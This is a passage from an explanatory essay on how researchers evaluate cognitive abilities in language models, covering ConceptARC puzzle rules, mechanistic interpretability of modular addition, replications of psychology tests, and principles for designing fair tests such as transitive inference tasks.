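| Green, blue, red | 3 1 2 | Blue | Red |

Another puzzle requires removing the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to remove the two smallest shapes, breaking ties by the digits that represent their colours. This rule fitted the examples but produced the wrong grid.

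### Accuracy and stated rules

Beger and colleagues conclude that accuracy can overstate the models' abstract reasoning when they work from text and understate it when they work from images. Both effects appear when we compare how often each model got the grid right with how often it stated the intended rule, whether or not the grid was right. The models could use Python in all these cases. For text, the figures for stating the intended rule combine the published percentages for right and wrong grids.

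| Model | Input | Right grid | Intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Text | 75.6% | 57.3% |
| o3 | Images | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Text | 55.0% | 57.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Images | 6.9% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Text | 60.4% | 46.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Images | 5.8% | 23.5% |

When given the puzzles as images, all three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. Many of their failures were visual errors, such as misjudging the size of the grid. The researchers found visual errors in 49% of the image puzzles they could assess for o3 and 77% for Gemini.

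When the tasks were given as text, accuracy overstated how often o3 and Gemini found the intended rule, but not how often Claude did. Claude stated the intended rule as often as o3, even though o3's grid accuracy was about 20 percentage points higher. Claude more often stated the right rule and then produced a wrong or badly formatted grid, while o3 more often got the grid right with some other rule. Ranking the models by accuracy would therefore suggest that o3 found the intended rule more often than Claude, which the stated rules do not support.

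### What an unintended rule shows

Claude's rule about digits is good evidence that it did not use the idea of the middle on that attempt, but much weaker evidence that it lacked the idea. When the researchers ran each model three times on 48 of the puzzles, a model's rules all fell into the same group in only about 55% of cases. Across all its attempts from text, o3 stated the intended rule at least once for 86% of the puzzles. A model is unlikely to hit on such a rule by luck, so o3 could probably find many concepts that it did not always use.

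Some unintended rules are also quite general. In a puzzle about inside and outside, Gemini changed magenta cells to black if they touched a black area that reached the edge of the grid. Being connected to the edge is close to a precise definition of being outside a closed shape, and it works for shapes of any size, though Beger and colleagues treat the rule as a substitute for the concept of containment. The rule's weakness is that it does not treat a group of cells as one object, so it would leave the centre of a large magenta block in place, whereas a person would probably remove the whole block.

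Other rules would fail more easily. In a puzzle about which shape is at the bottom of a stack, Claude chose the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. This worked on the puzzle's grids, probably because the other shapes covered part of the bottom one, but a thin shape on top could make it fail. The "unintended" group therefore includes both rules that depend on accidental features of the examples and fairly general rules that the designers did not have in mind.

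The researchers also tested whether a later model, GPT-5.2, depended on the usual digits. When they replaced the digits in the original ARC puzzles with symbols such as ! and &, its accuracy fell from 77% and 81% in two runs to 63% and 67%. The digits seem to have helped, but GPT-5.2 still solved most of the puzzles without them. Symbols may be harder for a model for other reasons, so a cleaner test would keep the digits and shuffle which colour each one stands for.

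Nobody has tested whether people would use similar tricks if they saw only digits. Beger and colleagues accept this, but reply that they are questioning whether high scores on the text version show that the models were using humanlike concepts, as other people had inferred.

All these comparisons rely on the rules the models stated. The stated rule matched the grid in more than 90% of cases, but a rule can match an answer without having produced it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which adds 36 and 59 along two paths at once. One estimates the sum, and the other finds its exact last digit, 5. If the estimate is in the low to middle 90s, the answer must be 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described carrying the 1, as children learn to do in school.

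Mitchell, who also worked on the ConceptARC study, writes in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* that a model's stated rules are only a first approximation to an explanation of why it gave its answer.

### Mechanistic chauvinism and anthropofabulation

Haiku adds 36 and 59 in an unusual way, but it would be odd to say that it can't add them because it doesn't carry the 1. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the assumption that a machine lacks a capacity if it solves the problem in a substantially different way from people, however well it does. They think competence depends on how general and flexible the method is. A program with a general method is competent at addition even if no person adds that way, but a program that looks up sums in a huge memorised list is not, because it can't handle a sum that isn't on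 the list.

A related bias, anthropofabulation, is comparing machines with an inflated picture of people. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, gives the example of expecting near-perfect accuracy before crediting a model with humanlike knowledge of grammar, while ignoring the mistakes people make. With ConceptARC, this bias would mean expecting a model to solve every puzzle when people got 27% of the grids wrong. Beger and colleagues avoided it by using real human answers as the comparison.

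Buckner introduced the term in *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum* in response to a long debate about Morgan's canon. The canon, which the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed in the 1890s, tells researchers not to explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental ability if a lower one can explain it. Curry says in *Morgan's Quaker gun and the species of belief* that people often misread the canon as a ban on mental explanations whenever a purely behavioural one is available. Curry takes Morgan to have asked only for the least mentalistic interpretation that is fair.

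In the puzzle about the middle colour, the canon is a reason to prefer the explanation that Claude sorted some digits over the explanation that it grasped the idea of the middle. This preference is reasonable here because Claude's stated rule supports the sorting explanation. But the canon only guards against crediting the subject with too much. Buckner argues that it doesn't prevent a researcher from applying it strictly to a model while assuming that people always use the higher ability.

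Buckner wants to give equal standing to the philosopher David Hume's principle that when people and animals do the same thing, we should give the same kind of explanation for both. Someone who followed both principles would check whether the models' answers come from digit-sorting and whether people's answers come from equally simple tricks.

### Adding numbers on a circle

The best-understood example of a general but non-human method comes from small networks that learned modular addition, in which only the remainder after division by a fixed number matters. On a clock, for example, three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, because 13 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 12. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113, and then worked out how it did this (*Progress measures for grokking via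 mechanistic interpretability*).

The network turns each number into an angle. The number a becomes 2πka/113, where k is a whole number. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, and combines the angles x and y for the two numbers using identities from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

It then gives each possible answer c a score of

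cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

This reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right remainder. A single value of k is not enough, because some wrong answers score almost as high. The network mainly used five values and added the scores together. The table shows the result if all five count equally:

| Possible answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
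| Too large by 1 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| Too large by 8 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

With k = 14 alone, the network could hardly distinguish the right answer from one that was 8 too large, but the other values of k separate the two.

Nanda and colleagues checked this explanation by removing parts of the network's calculation. Removing any of the five values made its answers much less reliable, while removing all the other values slightly improved them. Anyone who can read a clock knows the idea of going round a circle, as *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) points out, but people don't work out the time by multiplying cosines.

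The network trained on only 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, but it got nearly all of the other 8,900 or so right. So it was not using a lookup table of its training examples, which would have had no answers for those pairs. A table of all 12,769 sums would have scored just as well, so the score is evidence of a general method only because the researchers knew which pairs the network had trained on.

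The network's ability is still narrower than a person's. It cannot take 113 as an input or switch to a different divisor, while someone who understands remainders can do both.

### How memorised answers hide a general method

Earlier in training, the same network would have looked like a lookup table. It soon got all the training examples right but almost all new ones wrong. Its accuracy on new examples rose sharply only after about 10,000 passes through the training set. Researchers call this delayed improvement "grokking".

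Nanda and colleagues tracked the general method separately by measuring how well the network did with only its five values of k, and how well it did without them. They found three phases:

| Passes through the examples | Inside the network | Accuracy on new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | It memorises the training examples | Low |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | The general method forms | Low |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | The memorised answers fade | Rises to nearly 100% |

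As the second phase went on, removing the five values did more damage to the network's answers on the training examples, so the network was coming to rely on the general method long before its test score improved.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes the memorised answers as noise that interferes with the general method. The network's score for each possible answer combines the two. For a memorised pair, both raise the right answer's score, but for a new pair the memorised part can add misleading scores that outweigh the correct ones. Training also penalised large internal numbers, and the general method needed smaller ones than memorisation did, so the memorised answers gradually disappeared.

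Someone who tested the network after 9,000 passes would have concluded that it had only memorised its examples. This would have understated its capacity, though interference may not have been the only cause of the failures. The general method kept improving during the third phase, so it was probably not yet at full strength at 9,000 passes.

### Different methods with the same score

Zhong and colleagues found that small changes to a network's design can lead it to learn a different method. Some of their networks took the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle and used its direction to find the sum, instead of multiplying cosines and sines. The researchers call this the "pizza" method, because it divides the inside of the circle into slices, and the earlier one the "clock" method.

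The pizza method has a weakness that the clock method lacks. On a 12-hour clock, the point halfway between 1 and 7 is the centre, which has no direction. The same is true of 2 and 8, so the method gives the same result for both pairs, even though their sums are 8 and 10. The networks avoided this problem by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. A pizza network got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three. The complete network got all of them right, as did the clock network.

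Most networks used neither method in its usual form. Among the one-layer networks that reached perfect accuracy, only 34% arranged the numbers in circles. These networks also differ from each other, but none would qualify if a perfect score counted only when the method matched the human one.

How different two methods are depends on how closely we describe them. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the clock and pizza methods are versions of one more abstract procedure. The level of description also matters when comparing models with people. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as what month comes six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. The same set of just 28 units in the model helps with such sums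 for ordinary numbers, days and months.

In *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, the company Goodfire's summary of this work, its researchers say they suspect that readers use a different strategy from Llama's. But some people surely do find the month six months after August by counting August as month 8, adding 6 and subtracting 12. Llama's method looks human when described as converting months to numbers and adding them, but much less so when described in more detail, because the model represents each number as positions on several circles. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports a similar use of circles in three medium-sized language models.

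### Humans as the yardstick

One objection to accepting non-human methods is that we might have only human thinking to judge language models by. Humans are the only undisputed example of thinking that uses language, and the models learned from text that people wrote. Millière and Rathkopf reply that researchers have to start with human abilities but should not turn them into requirements. They borrow the philosopher Ali Boyle's term "investigative kinds" for categories that guide researchers without settling in advance what they may find. For example, someone who had seen only birds fly might look for feathers on a bat, but finding none would not show that bats can't fly.

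They also warn against putting facts about the brain into the definition of a capacity. If the definition of reasoning required neurons, no language model could reason, and experiments to test whether one does would be pointless.

If researchers revise their idea of a capacity as they learn how models work, they could loosen the definition until anything a model does well counts. One safeguard is to decide in advance which new cases a system with the capacity should be able to handle.

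Whether a system has a capacity is a separate question from whether it has the human form of it. The first depends on how well its method works across the cases the capacity covers. The second depends on whether it uses the concepts and steps that people use. The examples give different combinations of answers:

| Example | Does it have the capacity? | Is it the human form? |
|---|---|---|
| A list of memorised sums | No | No |
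| The network that adds on a circle | Yes, within its limited range | No |
| Claude's digit rule for the middle colour | This answer does not show it | No |
| o3 stating the intended rule but getting the grid wrong | Probably, for finding the rule | Probably similar in its concepts |

Chollet designed ARC to measure a *humanlike* form of intelligence, so it was not chauvinistic of Beger and colleagues to check whether the models used humanlike concepts. They also say that they do not regard the unintended rules as incorrect. It would be chauvinistic, however, to conclude from those rules alone that o3 can't reason abstractly.

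### Predicting what a system will do next

Whether a system solves a task the way people do can still matter in practice. People tend to predict what others will do by assuming they share the same concepts. Someone who had seen Claude pick the middle colour in several rows would expect it to choose blue from green, blue and red, but its digit rule gives red. Beger and colleagues argue that to generalise and explain their reasoning in ways people understand, models will need to grasp the abstractions people use. They accept that non-human reasoning may be better for some purposes, such as finding new patterns in scientific data.

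Strictly speaking, predicting what a system will do requires knowing its method, whether or not that method is human. Someone who knows that a network uses the pizza method with a single circle can predict that it will have trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. But researchers know this much about very few systems. For most users of a large model, the easiest way to guess what it will do is to assume that it shares their concepts, so hidden differences can make their guesses wrong.

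### Reading too much into a network

Looking inside a network can help identify its method, but this evidence can also mislead. Millière and Rathkopf warn that researchers can find a pattern that seems meaningful but contributes little to what the network does. They also see a risk of anthropomorphism, since a researcher may be looking for a human concept.

Millière describes three conditions for saying that a network represents something, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural. The network's internal numbers must carry the information, the network must use it, and it must be possible for the network to misrepresent it. Researchers can test the second condition by removing the information and checking whether performance drops. They can test the third by correcting the information inside the network when it gets a sentence wrong and checking whether its answer improves. The experiments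 on belief tracking also changed a model's internal state, so they provide stronger evidence than experiments that only find a pattern.

But such changes can be unrealistic. To show that Llama uses its circles to answer questions about months, researchers at Goodfire made the signals many times stronger than normal. They also describe their account as incomplete. Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of Claude's computation even on short prompts, and that some of what it finds may be an artefact of the tools. The explanation of the modular-addition network is much more complete, but that network had one layer and did one simple task.

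Failing to find a clear method inside a network is weak evidence that it doesn't have one. Networks that learned modular multiplication had seemed to use a complicated mixture of frequencies, suggesting a less orderly method than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that the mixture appeared because the analysis used a mathematical tool suited to addition. Using a tool suited to multiplication, the paper found that the network was turning multiplication into addition.

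For example, if we keep only remainders after division by 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. 3² leaves 2, and 3³ leaves 6. To multiply 2 by 6, we can therefore add the exponents to get 3⁵, or 243, which leaves a remainder of 5, just as 2 × 6 = 12 does. The earlier analyses missed the networks' orderly method because they looked for the wrong pattern.

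## Which test designs reduce both errors?

Researchers can easily check a published verdict by rerunning the test on a newer model. Zhong, Song and Li (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Possess Human-like Cognitive Abilities*, reviewed 101 papers that gave classic psychological tests to language models, then tried 14 of the studies on GPT-5.4 with its thinking mode turned off. They chose ten mainly because those studies had reported weak or missing abilities, and kept the conditions as close to the originals as they could. For the other four, which had reported strong abilities, they altered the items.

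### Reported failures, tested again

| Task | Earlier models | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ways to stop a dropped egg from breaking | About 80% of GPT-4o's ideas were conventional | Ideas in all ten categories of solution |
| Grouping words despite misleading clues | Far below contestants on the quiz show that supplied the puzzles | Still below people |
| Tracking beliefs | GPT-4o was weak in conversations among several people | 92.7% on simple stories, but unreliable on false beliefs in conversations and on inferring a belief from an action |
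| Predicting which sentences people will remember | GPT-4o's ratings did not predict people's memory | Same failure |
| Analogies in changed formats | GPT-4's scores often fell | Much steadier, except with several symbolic rules at once or reordered answer options |
| Learning from feedback | Often good already | Good, and more single-minded about the highest payoff |
| Making an estimate after reading an irrelevant cue | Cues pulled the estimates towards them | Less affected by meaningful cues, and about the same as GPT-4o with bare numbers |

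Some of the old conclusions are clearly out of date. GPT-5.4 seems to have largely overcome the problem that made earlier GPT models fail at scrambled-alphabet analogies, whether that problem was with the analogy or the counting.

However, these tests were already public, so a newer model may have trained on them. Ivanova (2023), in *Running Cognitive Evaluations on Large Language Models*, makes this objection to GPT-4's success on Kosinski's false-belief stories, which people had discussed widely online before he tested it. The objection applies only to the improvements. GPT-5.4 still fails to predict what people will remember, and this result is more convincing because any exposure to the test should have helped the model. Even so, it might do better with thinking turned on.

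### Reported successes, with altered items

GPT-5.4 did well on the altered versions of the other four studies. It scored 82 out of 100 for verbal creativity, 92.9% on working memory and executive function, 88.5% on a set of neuropsychological tasks and 20 out of 20 on stories about what one person thinks another believes. Most of its errors came on tasks that require holding information in mind while updating it. These results don't fit the claim in the paper's abstract that performance declines severely after minor changes in wording, though many of the older studies in the review do.

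Zhong and colleagues changed names, wording, the order of information and the format of the answer options, and added or removed irrelevant details. These alterations were fair to the model because they kept the logic of each question, so someone with the ability being tested should still answer correctly. But none of them changed the principle behind a question, the kind of change that made o1-preview fail on problems like the bat and ball. The results are therefore good evidence that rewording does not impair GPT-5.4's performance, but weak evidence that the model isn't retrieving familiar solutions.

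The main text also gives no human scores on the altered items and no GPT-5.4 scores on the originals, so a drop in performance can't be measured for either. The perfect score is also less precise than it looks, because if it came from 20 separate questions, a model that is right 86% of the time would get all of them right about 5% of the time.

Researchers can check for under-attribution by rerunning the tests that AI systems failed, and for over-attribution by altering the tests that the systems passed. Doing both for all 14 studies, with the original and newly written items side by side, would have been better.

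### Rules for designing a test

In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Mitchell gives six principles taken mostly from research on babies and animals. The right-hand column shows which error each mainly guards against.

| Principle | Error |
|---|---|
| Be aware of your own anthropomorphic bias | Over-attribution |
| Doubt every hypothesis, including your own, and run controls for other explanations | Over-attribution |
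| Vary the items to test robustness and generalisation | Over-attribution |
| Be curious about the mechanism behind the performance | Both |
| Distinguish performance from competence | Mostly under-attribution |
| Analyse the errors and publish negative results | Both |

Mitchell illustrates the principle about controls with a long dispute over whether babies prefer those who help others. In a 2007 experiment, babies watched one puppet help a climber up a hill and another push it down, and nearly all then reached for the helper. The researchers concluded that babies do prefer helpers. In 2012, another group noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill only in the helping scenes. When they moved the bounce to the hindering scenes, babies preferred the hinderer. The original team's lead author replied in 2015 that the new puppet shows differed in ways that might have kept babies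 from seeing that the climber had a goal. A replication across 37 laboratories in 2024 found no significant preference for the helper.

Ivanova's list has ten rules:

| Rule | Error |
|---|---|
| Consider the shortcuts a model might use | Over-attribution |
| Design careful control conditions | Over-attribution |
| Consider what the model may have learned about the test in training | Over-attribution |
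| Check whether success carries over to other tests | Over-attribution |
| Don't rely on minor changes to make new items | Over-attribution |
| Don't rely too much on crowdsourced or automatically generated items | Both |
| Give the same items to people | Mostly under-attribution |
| Test models and people under similar conditions | Mostly under-attribution |
| Don't assume that models solve the task as people do | Both |
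| Don't jump to conclusions | Both |

Both lists have more rules against over-attribution than against under-attribution. A researcher who followed only the rules against over-attribution would end up with the one-sided scepticism that Millière and Rathkopf criticise.

Ivanova uses the Winograd Schema Challenge, a 2012 test of common sense, to show why controls need so much care. In one item, a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because it's too small, and the test-taker must say what is too small. A paired item replaces "small" with "large", which changes the answer from the suitcase to the trophy. By 2020 language models were getting over 90% right, but more than a tenth of the original items could be solved by simple word association, such as linking "racecar" with "fast".

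Later researchers gave credit only when a model got both twin sentences right, which cut the expected score from guessing from 50% to 25%. They also tested models after deleting the part of each sentence needed to work out the answer. Models still beat chance, so the items contained clues that their designers had missed.

### Comparing models with real people

Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, tested the answer keys of nine benchmarks (standard sets of test questions for AI systems) on subjects such as irony, morality and other people's beliefs. They took 30 items from each benchmark and collected 2,685 answers from 117 people. On average, people agreed with the official answer 69.7% of the time. On a test of whether remarks are supportive, they agreed 45% of the time, slightly less than guessing would give. For example, "There's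 nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" is labeled unsupportive in the answer key, but people rated it 69 on average, on a scale where 100 is definitely supportive.

A model that answered exactly as these people did would score about 70% and seem to lack ordinary social understanding. How far a model scores below 100% is therefore a poor measure of how much it differs from people. The answer keys may still be right, since people make mistakes and these people answered with sliders rather than by choosing an option.

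Ying and colleagues make five recommendations:

- Use people's actual answers as the standard, from samples large enough to replicate.
- Compare the model with the whole spread of human answers.
- Record how strongly each person holds a view and how sure they are.
- Start from a theory of the ability and its parts. One review found 220 tasks and measures for theory of mind, and many AI tests use only false-belief stories.
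- Use richer tasks that resemble real situations.

Comparing a model with the spread of human answers changes what counts as a good score. Suppose 60% of people call a remark supportive, 40% don't, and the answer key records the majority view. A model that always gives the majority answer scores 100%, while one that reproduces the human split scores 60%. The second model matches the population better, though a single person might well give the same answer every time.

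Ying and colleagues limit their advice to tests of whether a system is humanlike. There is no reason to reward human mistakes in a mathematical proof. They also call for richer tasks, but a task that combines language, planning and social knowledge adds auxiliary demands.

### Fixing one error can cause the other

Most changes that make a test stricter can also make it unfair, and most kinds of help can give away the answer:

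| Change | Error it reduces | How it can cause the other error | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altering the items | Over-attribution | The new version needs an extra skill, such as counting | Test that skill separately, and give the items to people |
| Adding worked examples | Under-attribution | The examples show the method | Use examples that show only the answer format |
| Allowing longer reasoning | Under-attribution | The system finds the answer by trial and error | Report scores at several lengths, and limit attempts |
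| Spelling out a step in the story | Under-attribution | The added step is the inference under test | Report both versions |

*Principles of Animal Cognition to Improve LLM Evaluations* (Rane, Kirkman and colleagues, 2025) describes how changing a test can also create a new shortcut. Researchers tested whether macaques could tell pictures apart by the number of shapes in them. The monkeys might instead have compared how much of each picture was dark, so the researchers kept the total area of the shapes the same. But then the shapes were smaller in pictures that had more of them, which gave the monkeys another clue. The researchers had to vary the sizes as well, and used seven sets of pictures in all.

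A small set of test items also can't show whether a subject has learned the rule or memorised the answers. When pigeons were trained to choose the picture that matched a sample, those trained with 24 pictures memorised the answers, while those trained with up to 768 learned the rule.

Rane and colleagues advise researchers to be adversarial towards their own theories without putting the subject at a disadvantage. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, some researchers want language models and people to take identical tests, while others want tests suited to how each of them works. The right choice depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is that people do better than a model, both need the same instructions and practice. If the claim is that a model can't do something at all, the researcher should first try the conditions most likely to help it.

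### A worked design: transitive inference

Rane and colleagues' case study is transitive inference, the ability to work out how two things compare from their relations to other things. If team A beat team B and B beat C, you would guess that A is better than C. *Humans and animals can both think logically*, an article in Popular Science, reports that most species researchers have tested can do this, from primates to insects. The following design applies the rules above to a language model.

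The usual laboratory version has five ordered items, A to E. The subject learns the four neighbouring pairs (A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E) and then has to choose between B and D, each of which was correct in one training pair and incorrect in another. Choosing between A and E would be too easy, because A was always correct and E was always incorrect.

The philosopher Colin Allen (2006) describes a long disagreement about what success on this task shows. Some researchers take it as direct evidence that animals reason. Others explain it by associative conditioning, in which the animal picks whichever item has the stronger link with reward. B and D have equal records, but B has appeared beside A, which always wins, and D beside E, which always loses. If some of a neighbour's value rubs off, B comes out ahead. In this illustration, each item gains a fifth of its neighbours' average:

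| Item | Share of comparisons won | Neighbours' average | Resulting value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.10 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| E | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The values fall into the right order although nothing in the calculation represents an order. A subject could pass by comparing 0.65 with 0.55.

To control for this, the researcher can present D over E nine times as often as the other pairs. D then wins nine of its ten comparisons, and its value rises to 0.91 while B's stays at 0.65. A subject that relies on these values should switch to D, while one that has worked out the order should still choose B, because the extra presentations don't change the order. A language model receives no food, but it could use the same shortcut by counting how often each name appears as the winner in the prompt.

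Written items create other shortcuts. A model could pick the earlier letter of the alphabet, so the items need invented names. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025), which uses a related task to study deception in language models, also uses made-up names so that models can't answer from what they already know. The example in *How do we generalize?* (2021), a review of research on generalisation, would not meet this requirement because it compares the prices of pineapples, kiwifruit and oranges. The statements should also come in random order, and half should use the opposite wording ("lighter than" instead of "heavier than"), or the model could choose whichever name comes first.

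"Heavier than" is also a better relation to test than "beat". A team might lose to D even if it beat a team that beat D, so a model could lose a point for reasonably answering that the result is uncertain.

People in the comparison group should read the same statements and instructions as the model, and be able to look back at them as the model can. *How do we generalize?* notes that experimenters usually tell people which inference they expect, whereas animals have to discover it through reward. Some studies have removed this difference by giving people rewards and no explanation. In a second condition, people and models could likewise get no explanation, but choose one item from each pair, learn whether they were right, and be able to see a record of their earlier choices. Any practice questions should be about something unrelated, such as which of two words is longer, so that they teach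 the answer format and nothing about ordering.

Each set of statements should use new names. The researcher asks about B and D in both orders and counts the set as correct only if both answers are right. Random guessing scores 25% on average, and always choosing the first option scores zero. With 200 sets, a guesser would score between about 19% and 31% in 19 experiments out of 20. The researcher should also ask the model about the pairs in the statements, and about B and D in a version that states their relation directly. The model should take the whole test with and without written reasoning.

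| Result | Conclusion it counts against |
|---|---|
| The model switches to D when D over E appears nine times | It worked out the order |
| It still chooses B in that version | It was only counting wins |
| It gets the stated pairs wrong | Its errors on B and D show that it can't make the inference |
| It is right about B and D only when the text states their relation | The wording or answer format caused its failures |
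| It succeeds only when it can write out its reasoning | It lacks the capacity altogether |
| People do just as badly | The failure sets the model apart from people |

Researchers have to collect these results from each model separately, because an average over several models could hide differences like those found among pigeons. Drake University's *relational learning*, a page on one laboratory's research, reports that some pigeons rely on reward values and others don't. Damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, impaired only the pigeons that weren't using reward values.

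Longer series would make the test more informative. Allen points out that researchers refined the associative explanations on the five-item task, and that it is unclear how well these explanations extend to larger sets, such as a primate group with scores of members. A seven-item series also lets researchers compare B with F. A model that links the statements one at a time needs four of them to compare B with F but only two to compare B with D, so it should make more mistakes on B and F. The Drake laboratory's work suggests that animals may instead arrange the items along a mental line, where close neighbours are easier to confuse, which would make B and F the easier pair.

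### Proposals for whole batteries

Even a well-designed test of transitive inference covers one narrow ability. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), proposes a much broader assessment. The assessment is meant to track progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and covers ten faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions, problem solving and social cognition.

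Several tasks in different formats would test each faculty. The items would stay private, and an independent group would check them and the results. A representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would take the same tasks as the system, with the same instructions and tools. The resulting profile would show what percentage of people the system outperforms on each faculty.

Private items reduce contamination, and varied formats make it less likely that one awkward format will hide an ability. Reporting a profile of separate scores also keeps a high average from hiding a weakness in memory. But percentiles rely on human norms, which raises the problem of measurement invariance, because a test may not measure the same ability in an AI system as it does in people.

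Percentiles are also easy to misread. Burnell and colleagues write that a system above the human median on all ten faculties can match at least half of the sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but the system beats a person on every faculty only if that person falls below the median on all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, about one person in 1,000 would do so. Human abilities tend to be correlated, so the real figure would be higher, but it would reach half only if the same people were below the median on every faculty.

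The framework is also meant to measure what a system can do, regardless of how. But its definition of reasoning normally excludes automatic pattern matching, and a score alone can't rule that out. Similarly, Burnell and colleagues want to test whole systems, including any built-in tools, but they acknowledge that a system with a search engine could pass a history test without remembering any history.

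Another approach is to calibrate tests on AI systems alone. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), an Oxford master's thesis, estimates abilities from the scores of many language models on a public leaderboard. When researchers apply the factor analysis that psychologists use for people, they tend to find one dominant factor that mostly reflects model size. Kearns instead built a statistical model in which a system's size affects its abilities, and both its abilities and measurement error affect its scores. It fitted the data better than ordinary factor analysis and predicted scores on other benchmarks better than a method based on size and performance trends.

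This approach doesn't assume that a language model belongs to a human population. But its results depend on which models are on the leaderboard, and researchers still have to decide what each estimated ability is. Kearns argues that combining many imperfect benchmarks should give a better estimate than any one of them. That works when the benchmarks' errors are independent. If larger models have memorised more of every benchmark, combining the scores will preserve the error and may make it look like an ability. The method that Burden and colleagues used on game-playing agents doesn't need a population, but researchers have to specify each task's demands in advance.

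The Turing test assesses whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. "The next Turing tests" (*Science*, August 2026) rejects human likeness as the goal. It proposes three other standpoints, according to *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a summary from CHIA, the Cambridge research centre where one of the article's authors works. Diversity concerns whether a system has the right strengths and weaknesses for a particular role. Partnership concerns whether working with the system empowers people or makes them lose skills. Systemicity concerns its wider and longer-term effects on society.

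| Approach | Main gain | Main loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ten faculties compared with people | Broad coverage and a familiar scale | Relies on human norms |
| Calibration on AI systems | No need to treat a model as a person | Results depend on the choice of models and are harder to interpret |
| Suitability for a role and effects on people | Measures what users and society care about | Doesn't isolate what the system itself can do |

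Judging a system by how well it performs its role avoids some of the errors in this field. A school choosing an arithmetic tutor can measure whether pupils learn more with it and can still do arithmetic without it. The school doesn't need to know whether the tutor would pass a test for seven-year-olds. But good results may come from the teacher, the pupils or the narrow range of questions they ask. If the school wants to use the system for geometry, it can't infer from the arithmetic results whether the tutor can reason about shapes, so it will need to test that capacity.
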